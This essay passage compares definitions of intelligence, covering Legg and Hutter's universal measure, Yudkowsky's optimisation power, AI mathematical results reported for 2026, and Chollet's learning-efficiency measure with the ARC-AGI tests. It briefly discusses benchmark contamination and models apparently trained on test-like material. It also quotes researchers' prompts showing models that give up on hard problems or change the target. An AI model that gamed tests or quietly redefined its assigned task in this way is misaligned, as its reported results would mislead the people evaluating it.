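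Hackenburg and colleagues' trials show that AI can change strangers' opinions by text more than champion debaters can, though its lead vanished in the one condition that limited the length and speed of its messages. The trials had no opposing speaker and no right answers. They did not test whether AI understands British policy better than the debaters do, which would require asking both of them questions with checkable answers.

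## Solving unfamiliar problems as the measure

In 1909 the chemist Fritz Haber worked out a new way to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, the raw material of artificial fertiliser. Farmers now rely on his method to feed billions of people. Humans owe most of their power over the rest of nature to solutions like this one, and without them would still be gathering wild plants, however well they argued. This is the main reason to judge intelligence by the ability to solve new problems.

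Anyone can also check a solution regardless of who produced it. Haber's apparatus made ammonia whatever other chemists thought of him, whereas a debater's success depends on the judge. Checking a solution is often far easier than finding one, so a weak judge can mark the work of a much stronger solver. For example, one unsolved problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, includes this problem in a benchmark of unsolved problems, each with a program that checks any proposed answer. A laptop can check a grid in about a second by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, but the number of possible grids has more than 134,000 digits.

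### A formula that covers every problem

Solving one problem is weak evidence of general ability, because a narrow specialist or a lucky guesser might also solve it. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a measure that covers every problem a computer could generate, so that people, dogs, flies and chatbots could be placed on one scale. IQ scores were unsuitable because they only rank a person against other people, and a machine might be many times better than any of them. The test also couldn't rely on instructions, because a fly can't follow them. Legg and Hutter therefore used rewards to guide the agent, as experimenters use food to guide animals.

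At each step the agent acts, and its environment returns something to observe and a reward. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could run, provided the total reward in each never exceeds 1.
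- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it on a chosen reference machine, which is an idealised computer that can run any program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The weights are a numerical form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Legg and Hutter point out that Raven's progressive matrices, a well-known test for humans, rewards the same preference. The correct continuation of each sequence of shapes follows the simplest pattern.

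Suppose only two environments exist. "Repeat" rewards the agent for pressing the same button as last time, and "Primes" rewards it for pressing a button only on turns 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. On the first reference machine, the shortest program for "Repeat" is 2 bits long and the shortest for "Primes" is 5 bits (unrealistically short, but easy to calculate with), so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. The second machine has a built-in command for testing prime numbers but needs more code to recall the last move, so "Repeat" takes 5 bits and "Primes" takes 2.

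| | Reward in Repeat | Reward in Primes | Score on first machine | Score on second machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent P | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9/4 + 0.1/32 = 0.228 | 0.9/32 + 0.1/4 = 0.053 |
| Agent Q | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6/4 + 1.0/32 = 0.181 | 0.6/32 + 1.0/4 = 0.269 |

P is the more intelligent agent on the first machine. On the second, Q scores five times as high as P, although both agents behave exactly as before.

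The choice of machine matters little in data compression but can matter a great deal in Legg and Hutter's formula. A program written for one machine will run on another with a translator in front of it, so the two measures of complexity never differ by more than the translator's length, which is negligible for a large file. In the formula, complexity is an exponent, so a translator of only 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the resulting scores are "entirely subjective". An unlucky choice of machine can even make AIXI, the theoretical agent Hutter designed as an ideal, misbehave drastically.

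*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that the obvious repair, requiring a "natural" machine that needs only a short translator to run on some standard machine, still leaves someone to choose the standard machine. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) argue that a simple machine is a reasonable choice in practice. They use one to build a practical test that estimates the score, which no computer can calculate exactly.

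The formula also gives complex environments almost no weight, a fault that matters more for a definition based on hard problems. As *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) explains, almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest. A program that posed a famous theorem as a problem and checked the proof would probably be thousands of bits long, so its weight would be below 1 in 10^300. An agent could gain more by improving slightly at a trivial guessing game than by proving every theorem in this section. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor but keeps what looks like the soundest part of the proposal, relating intelligence to the quality of decisions in a wide range of environments.

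### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky divides intelligence into prediction, which is working out what will happen, and steering, which is acting so that what happens is what the agent wants. *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) gives a way to put a number on steering. Yudkowsky counts the outcomes at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one it achieved, and divides by the number of all possible outcomes. The result is the chance of doing as well at random. The number of bits is how many times in a row a fair coin would have to land heads to be equally unlikely:

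bits = log₂(all possible outcomes / outcomes at least as good)

A driver with ten deliveries can make them in 3,628,800 different orders. The 36 shortest routes make up 1 in 100,800 of these, so finding one of them counts as 16.6 bits. Finding the single shortest route counts as 21.8 bits.

This number leaves out effort. A program that tries all 3,628,800 orders gets the same 21.8 bits as a driver who sees the answer from a glance at the map, and one reader objected in the comments that the measure does not account for the number of trials. Another reader noted that wealth and power also help people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" and does not equate it with this number. "Efficient" refers to resources and "cross-domain" to range, two of the things that every claim about smartness has to specify.

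The number also depends on what would have happened otherwise. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such measures, makes this explicit by including a default distribution over outcomes. If the driver would otherwise have picked at random from the 100 shortest routes suggested by an app, finding the shortest scores only 6.6 bits. Someone has to choose this default, as with Legg and Hutter's reference machine. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems and treats the measure as an ideal to compare practical methods with.

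### What AI solved in 2026

Neither formula can score a real AI system on hard problems, so people count solved problems instead. Mathematics has the longest lists of them. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reported that AI's greatest mathematical successes so far had come on problems posed by one twentieth-century mathematician, Paul Erdős, but much bigger results followed within weeks.

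In September OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for how fluids flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), the computer-checked proof shows that a smooth outside force can make the equations "blow up", or produce infinite speeds. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof and a computer-checkable version in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The conjecture implies two other central conjectures in every dimension, including the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room it takes to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions only the year before.

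Also in October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. One of them concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. A formula predicts roughly how many prime numbers lie below any number x, and the hypothesis limits its error to roughly the square root of x. The October result limited the error to roughly x^(7/8) (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). For the primes below 10^24, that allows an error of around 10^21, whereas the hypothesis allows about 10^12.

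On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof took up more than 250,000 pages in writing.

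The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took about a day to check (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's standard mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the library's statement. Several proof-checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof, and two of these programs have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof. Nobody had to trust Alpöge or Claude, or understand the argument. The checks establish that the proof is right without explaining it (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026), so understanding it may take years.

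The most careful attempt to count these results is by Damon Binder, an AI risk researcher who posts as djbinder. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most in a single year was four. Of the top 300, 95 were solved in 2026. A passage quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) attributes 88 of these to AI systems or people working with them, and seven to people alone.

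djbinder calls AI "superhuman" at finding solutions to open problems, and for this one ability the description seems fair. The split of 88 to seven does not measure AI alone against people alone, though. Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, so the Riemann hypothesis is a result for a team of human and machine, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Mathematicians who might have solved a problem unaided in 2024 would also now use AI and count towards the 88.

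Outside pure mathematics, Claude settled a historical question about cryptography. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves that software uses for digital signatures. Each curve came from a "seed" number that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation, and some people suspected a hidden weakness. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available story was that an NSA employee had made the seeds from a joke phrase like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Faridi's *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the phrase. In less than half an hour, Claude worked out that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock.

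Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, checked the answer by rewriting the method and reproducing the seeds. The seed for the curve P-256, for example, comes from a clock reading on 16 August 1997. Valsorda calculates that choosing among clock readings and outputs would have given the NSA barely 30 bits of freedom, or about a billion options. A technique cryptographers had proposed for hiding a weakness relied on 70 bits. No one has yet explained why the method produces about twice as many valid seeds as the standard contains.

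If we adopt this definition because solving problems brings power over the world, these results have not yet brought much. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, but has no doubt that some would follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported improved attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affects any system in use. Attacks on codes could become practical much sooner than results about prime numbers, since a thief could immediately use a somewhat better attack on a deployed system.

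### What counts as a new problem

"Novel" can mean that a problem is absent from the AI's training data, that it is unlike anything in that data, or that nobody has solved it. A problem often fits one of these meanings but not another.

| Problem | Absent from the training data | Unlike anything in it | Unsolved by anyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplying two random 30-digit numbers | Almost certainly | No | Almost certainly |
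| An exam question written last week | Yes | Usually not | No |
| The origin of the NIST seeds | The answer was | No, programs often start generators from the clock | Yes, until October 2026 |
| The Riemann hypothesis | The proof was | Unclear until people understand the proof | Yes, until November 2026 |

The multiplication shows that "unsolved" means little unless capable people have tried and failed. Epoch AI therefore asks mathematicians who contribute unsolved problems to *FrontierMath* how many others have seriously attempted each one. Answers range from 2–4 to 50–100. Contributors also estimate how long the person best placed to solve the problem would need to have an even chance of doing so.

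If a benchmark's answers were in the training data, the benchmark is contaminated, and a high score may reflect memory. Developers can check for this by searching the training data for runs of words that also appear in the test. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that OpenAI did this for GPT-3, using runs of about 13 words. A bug left some test questions in the training data, and by the time the company noticed, retraining would have cost too much. This kind of search also misses translations and paraphrases.

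Outsiders rarely have the training data, so they look for signs in the model's output that it has memorised the test. They can give it the first half of a question and see whether it produces the second half word for word. They can also compare the probability it assigns to the questions in their published order and in a shuffled order, which shouldn't matter if the model wasn't trained on the file. Some benchmark makers put a long random string in the test file, because a model that can reproduce the string must have been trained on the file. The most informative check is to write new questions of equal difficulty. If a model gets 90% of the old questions right and 78% of the new ones, memorisation probably accounts for most of the 12-point gap. All these checks can reveal contamination, but a clean result doesn't rule it out.

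A model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody has solved, but a problem listed as unsolved may have a published solution that the list's keeper missed. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős problems, replied that GPT-5 had found solutions already in print.

Ideas can also leak before publication, and a search of published text would not detect this. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies seeing the work and says that prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool could not have influenced the model.

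A new solution may have familiar ingredients. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite tricks, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two of the October problems. The problems "could not be farther apart", and Sauer calls the solutions "deeply creative". The trick was in the literature, but its use on those problems was new. Both solutions count as novel under the definition used here, which depends only on whether the solution was available to the solver. Someone who requires a problem to be unlike anything in the training data could reasonably disagree.

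### Ready-made questions

*Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) gives a wry recipe for mathematical research with AI, in which the researcher finds an open problem that a respected mathematician has written down, pastes it into a leading model with a few words of encouragement, and waits an hour or two. The recipe works because someone else has already turned a vague curiosity into an exact question whose answer others can check. Most difficult work doesn't start with such a question. A hospital manager deciding which ward to close gets no precise statement of the problem, and may not know even years later whether the decision was right.

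Both formal definitions share this limit. Legg and Hutter's environments give rewards, and Yudkowsky's measure in bits requires a known order of preference, so in each case someone has already decided what counts as success. Advocates of the problem-solving definition can reply that it covers the hospital case and that only the measurement is difficult. The NIST seeds support this reply a little, because the task was to find where some numbers had come from, with no indication of what kind of answer to look for. But the answer was easy to check, and there is no comparable evidence that AI surpasses people on problems whose answers can't be checked quickly.

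A success rate also depends on how many problems were attempted. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives this as a reason for keeping a fixed set of unsolved problems, since impressive solutions don't show how many attempts failed. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get its 372 October results. Leech and colleagues report that 63% of the 372 were full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems posed. They also found that 42% came with complete Lean certificates, that OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs, and that 14 others had needed repairs. The low rate doesn't undermine the claim that AI is ahead, because no human could solve 6% of such a list in a lifetime, but it does mean that a typical open problem was still beyond AI in October.

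### Search and insight

Chess once looked like a test of deep thought, but Legg and Hutter note that brute-force search can largely handle it. Perhaps mathematics will turn out the same way, with AI trying so many arguments that one eventually works. If so, a long list of solved problems would be good evidence of how much computing power AI companies have, but weak evidence of intelligence.

Blind search can't be the whole explanation, because there are far too many possible proofs. An argument of 100 steps with ten options at each has 10^100 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A system that finds the right one in hours must reject nearly all the bad options without trying them, which is a large part of what people call insight. Leech and colleagues also report that the October results took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing each, so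 large teams of AI agents can't explain them.

The kinds of result AI has produced are also good evidence against the idea that it mainly hunts for counterexamples. A counterexample disproves a general claim with a single case, so it is what a fast, unimaginative search would be best at finding. In djbinder's top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in OpenAI's October release. However, these figures can't show how AI found the other four-fifths of the proofs.

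A subtler doubt is that AI only recombines what people have already found. Epoch AI wrote in July 2026 that even the most impressive AI results so far had applied known techniques, and that developing new theory from scratch would be a significant step forward. It is unclear whether the October result on the Riemann hypothesis did so. According to Leech and colleagues, its proof introduces a new sieve (a tool for counting numbers such as primes), but the proof's text describes the contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The November proof may contain new theory, but few people, if any, understand it well enough to judge. The standard itself may also be too strict. Sauer repeats a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks that they reuse, and by that account a test that disqualified recombination would disqualify most mathematicians too.

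*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that learning from human work doesn't limit an AI to human ability. It imagines training an AI to predict the planetary positions that the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded in the late 1500s. Brahe never found the laws behind them, but discovering those laws would help the AI improve its predictions. The page also acknowledges that language models trained on orbits have failed to apply Newton's mechanics, so the argument shows only that such a discovery is possible. The results of 2026 are better evidence that AI can surpass the people it learns from.

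### The invention gap

Chemists already knew that the world needed fertiliser when Haber chose his problem, but someone had to see that nitrogen in the air was the thing to work on. Deciding which questions are worth asking, and inventing the concepts needed to ask them, may be a separate skill from answering them. Some researchers call AI's shortfall in this skill the "invention gap", and ARC-AGI-4, a planned addition to a series of puzzle benchmarks, is meant to target it.

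Mathematicians have long valued the ability to form new concepts and pose good problems. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis plays down one paper's theorem and says the real innovation was the two definitions that made it possible, which later appeared in a 700-page book. The open problems that AI has been solving also came from this kind of work. Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that the supply of good ones is "being mined in a non-renewable fashion" and could run short.

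Anthropic's cryptography research in July suggests that AI still needed considerable direction. The model found the attacks, but a person had to insist on the goal. Willison reproduces some of the researchers' prompts. In one, a researcher complains that models tend to think such problems are impossible and so don't try. In others, a researcher tells the model not to change the target and to look for something worth publishing.

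One reply is that nobody can solve a hard problem without posing smaller ones. A proof of 17 million lines must contain many intermediate claims, and Claude and Alpöge had to decide which were worth proving. This shows some skill at asking questions, though they all served a goal that Bernhard Riemann had set in 1859. A solver choosing a new goal has much less to go on, because no proof checker can test whether a question is interesting.

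The other reply is that the invention gap, even if real, doesn't count against the definition. Someone who solves problems that defeated every expert for a century is smarter than those experts in an important sense, even if other people posed the problems. That seems right, but it narrows the claim. A test of invention would probably have to be slow, since the usual sign of a good question or definition is that other people later use it. Leech and colleagues note one later paper that builds on the October result about the Riemann hypothesis, but its question also came from people.

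## Learning quickly as the measure

The third definition, skill-acquisition efficiency, measures intelligence solely by how little preparation a person or AI system needs to reach a given level of skill. Correct answers alone don't show how much preparation they took. If one student passes a chemistry exam after a weekend of study and another gets the same mark after a year, most people would call the first one smarter.

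The best-known case for this definition is Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which argues that developers can give a system skill at a task by supplying training data or by writing knowledge directly into it. Either way, the result may be a chess champion that can't learn draughts. Its skill at chess reflects how much work its developers did, and is little evidence of how it would handle a task that neither it nor they had foreseen.

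Chollet therefore separates the learner from the skill it produces. A procedure that trains a neural network to play a video game is a learner. The finished network, which Chollet calls a "skill program", can play the game but no longer learns. He reserves the word "intelligence" for the learner. The distinction matters because a quick learner that debates badly today can practise and improve, while a system with only stored skill cannot adapt when the task changes.

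Chollet presented this as a definition researchers could use, not as the one true definition. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but questions whether that is all people mean by the word. This doubt seems reasonable, since an elderly judge may be slow to learn new software and still give wiser rulings than a younger colleague who learns it in an hour.

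### A formula for learning efficiency

Like Legg and Hutter's formula, Chollet's measures information by the length in bits of the shortest program that would produce something. The intelligence of a learner over a chosen set of tasks is

I = average over tasks T of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ], summed over every curriculum C that brings the learner up to the required skill

- θ is the level of skill that counts as good enough at the task, and ω is the value of reaching it.
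- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of practice and feedback, and p(C) is its probability.
- P stands for priors: the share of the shortest good-enough solution that the learner already has at the start.
- E stands for experience: the relevant information that practice offers and the learner doesn't yet have, added up over every step and divided by the length of the solution.
- GD is generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1. Take the shortest program that would have done perfectly in practice, and add everything the learner started with. GD is the share of the solution that is still missing.

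Suppose the shortest good solution to a game is 1,000 bits long, and two learners each start with 200 of those bits. Ten lessons contain 80 relevant bits each. The fast learner absorbs each lesson fully the first time, so its experience is 800 bits. The slow learner retains only 8 bits of each lesson per pass, so it needs ten passes through the ten lessons. Each lesson contains 80 bits that are new to it on the first pass, 72 on the second, and so on down to 8, so its experience is 440 bits per lesson and 4,400 in total. Both learners reach the same skill. In the table, GD is 0.5 for both of them, and ω, θ and the probability of success are all 1.

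| Learner | Priors (P) | Experience (E) | Generalisation difficulty (GD) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slow | 0.2 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Preloaded | 0.9 | 0.1 | At most 0.1 | At most 0.10 |

The slow learner needed ten times as many lessons as the fast learner, but its score is between a fourth and a fifth as high. The gap in scores is smaller than the gap in lessons because part of each repeated lesson was no longer new to the slow learner, and both learners had the same priors.

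The third learner had 900 of the 1,000 bits built in and needed only one short lesson. Its priors and experience add up to the same total as the fast learner's. But because it lacked only 100 bits at the start, its GD can't exceed 0.1, so it scores no better than the slow learner. A system with the whole solution built in would score zero, however well it played.

As with Legg and Hutter's measure, no one can calculate the exact numbers for a real system, and someone has to choose the tasks and their values. Chollet accepts the need to choose, rejects a single scale for all minds, and proposes measuring AI on tasks that matter to people. Since measuring priors exactly is impractical, he recommends comparing only learners that start with similar knowledge, setting a skill level they can all reach, and measuring how much experience each needs to reach it.

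### Speed of adaptation

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, keep Chollet's emphasis on learning but drop generality as a goal. They define "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as the ability to learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They measure it by how fast a system learns new skills. They argue that a checklist of skills would never be complete, but anyone can time how long a system takes to learn a new task.

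Goldfeder and colleagues base their case against generality on human limits. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, yet an ordinary computer program beats him easily, so they argue that he is bad at chess by any standard except the human one. They think people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive the tasks they are unable to learn. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has objected that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

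Goldfeder and colleagues also predict that specialists will beat generalists, because a system that spreads limited resources over many tasks has less for each. The results from 2026 don't obviously support this, since general-purpose language models proved theorems and also did best on the learning tests described below. But they allow that a general model may succeed by specialising internally, which makes the prediction hard to test.

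Whether a program learns faster than a person can depend on whether speed is measured in hours or in examples. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero taught itself chess in nine hours by playing 44 million games against itself. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. AlphaZero learned in far less time than any person could, but it needed far more games. Goldfeder and colleagues approve of learning from self-play and large-scale simulation, so the 44 million games would presumably trouble them less than they would trouble Chollet. His formula lowers a program's score for all the relevant information in those games that the program was slow to absorb.

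### Puzzles with three examples

Chollet's 2019 paper introduced a test now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and in each pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver gets one more starting grid and must draw the result exactly. In one task, the solver must draw blue diamonds symmetrically around red lines.

The design controls each term of the formula without calculating any. Everyone gets the same few examples, which limits experience. The tasks avoid words, arrows and anything else a person has to be taught. They require only knowledge that developmental psychologists think people are born with, such as the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, and a sense of small numbers and simple geometry. Every task has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 tasks private, so developers couldn't prepare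 for them.

The test remained difficult for AI for about five years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved roughly 20% of the private tasks by brute-force search. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which now runs the tests, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that larger language models alone made little progress. In 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model continues training on the examples in each puzzle. At the end of that year OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, did much better. By February 2026 the best model scored above 96%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026).

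ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format of the first version but made the rules more intricate, with several steps that depend on one another. An average task takes a person about five minutes, up from 30 seconds in the first version. The top competition entry in 2025 scored 24% and cost 20 cents per task in computing (*ARC Prize 2025* (2026)). By February 2026, commercial models using far more computing power had reached 84.6%.

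Some of this progress was probably the kind of skill that Chollet said developers could buy. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times over. The foundation believes something like this happened, whether on purpose or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the puzzles as grids of numbers, without naming the test or saying which colour each number stood for. The model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the right colours. Vahdati and colleagues also note that the winners of the 2025 competition needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24%.

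### Games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the puzzles with 135 simple video games, 110 of them private. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. AI models are told only that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win.

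The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then carry out a plan. Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Nothing moves until the player does, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers rejected levels that random play would win more than once in 10,000 attempts.

The score depends on action efficiency, which is how few moves a player needs to complete an unfamiliar level compared with people. Thinking is free, and only moves count. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the baseline for a level is the median number of moves among those who completed it on their first attempt. If that median is h and the AI needs a moves, the AI's score for the level is

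S = (h / a)²

If people need 10 moves and the AI needs 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the score is 1%. An AI that needs twice as many moves as people gets 25%. Without the square it would get 50%, which the designers considered too generous. In the earlier invented example, Machine A took 900 moves on a level where the median person took 200, so it would score 4.9%. Machine B took 600 and would score 11.1%. Machine C took 140 and would get the maximum score, which the designers set slightly above 100% so that one lucky shortcut couldn't distort a whole result.

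In practice a model would never get that 1%, because the April 2026 rules, to save money, stop a model once it has used five times the human median number of moves on a level. A model that needed 100 moves where people need 10 would be stopped at 50 and get nothing, so the lowest possible score for a completed level is 4%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5, and a model that matches people on the first three levels but can't finish the fourth gets 6/15, or 40%.

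### From below 1% to fewer moves than people

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which came later, also scored below 1%. The best verified score in July was 7.78%, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, but two months later the test was close to saturation.

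| 2026 | Model | Score when it keeps only its written notes | Score when it also keeps its earlier reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |

Because of the cap, a score near 100% can't show how far ahead of people a model is, but the number of moves can. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, when it could keep its reasoning, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. On average it used 51.7% fewer, or about 48 moves where the median player needed 100. The foundation had tested about 500 people, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline leaves out everyone who failed a level, so Astra's lead over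 the median person tested was, if anything, larger.

Before the launch, the foundation's researchers expected action efficiency to keep separating humans from AI. They thought that even a model that could finish a game would need much more exploration than a person. That is still true of brute-force methods, but the leading models' results turned out to be almost all-or-nothing. A model that figures out how a game works generally completes it in about as many moves as a person. If so, the low scores in the spring came mostly from games that models had failed to understand, and were a poor measure of how efficiently they learned the games they did understand.

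Astra's notes give some idea of how it learned. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which steps it had planned. In a separate trial that let it write code, it played a maze game with guards. It wrote a program to find its way, then added rules for combat and the guards' patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

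ARC Prize called the result a milestone but did not call Astra an AGI, and it had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system was an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra met the efficiency requirement in these games, but they are a very narrow sample of the skills humans can acquire. Each game has fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike most of what people learn at work or at home.

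It is also unclear how much of the jump between July and September reflects better learning in general. The foundation's official ranking excludes systems that it can tell were specially prepared for the test, but outsiders can't see whether a company has trained a model on thousands of similar games. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes such training less useful but doesn't rule it out.

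The foundation's annual competition tests cheaper systems, which must run on limited hardware without internet access. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results announced on 4 December. Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, the level required for its grand prize, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, up from 24% a year before. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize for that test went unclaimed. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

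### What counts as experience

Astra needed half as many moves as people, but it had read a great deal before it started playing. Joscha Bach's standard for AGI is a system that has read far less than a person and still learns and reasons better, which is in effect an objection to every result in the table above. If a machine has to absorb much of the internet before it can learn a simple game as fast as a passer-by in San Francisco, it looks like a poor learner.

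Language models are trained on far more words than a child encounters. The organisers of the BabyLM challenge, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3.1, the model in the Oxford-style debates described earlier, on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). That is nearly 12 trillion words, or more than 100,000 times as many.

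Children don't learn only from words. LeCun has often pointed out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second, that is about 115 trillion bytes, nearly twice as much as Llama's training text. But much of what a child sees is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth learn to talk and reason without visual data, so the extra bytes can't explain most of the human advantage.

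Another reply is that the comparison leaves out evolution. A newborn is the product of hundreds of millions of years of it, while a language model starts from random numbers. On this view, training corresponds to evolution and childhood together, and the fair comparison is between a trained model and an adult who both see a new game for the first time, as in ARC-AGI-3.

| Counting from | A person's experience | A model's experience | More efficient |
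| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The first move of a new game | The moves in that game | The moves in that game | GPT-6 Astra |
| Birth, or the start of training | Under 100 million words by 13, plus sight, touch and play | Trillions of words, plus practice on tasks | The person, unless sight counts byte for byte |
| The start of evolution | Everything that shaped human ancestors | The same, since people wrote the text and designed the model | No agreed way to tell |

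Chollet's paper gives two reasons to doubt that evolution gives humans a head start comparable to a model's training. One is that evolution passes on very little information. Humans can only inherit knowledge of facts that stay true for a very long time and affect survival, and they share most of what they inherit with other primates. The human genome would fit in less than a gigabyte, whereas Llama's training text takes up about 60,000 gigabytes, so the genome can't contain nearly as much knowledge as a model gets from training.

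The other reason is that evolution may have given people a way of learning as well as knowledge, and Chollet treats these differently. A fair test should cancel out the head start that inborn knowledge of a task gives a learner, but not an inborn ability to learn, which is what the test is meant to measure. If people learn quickly because evolution made them good learners, then they are smarter by this definition.

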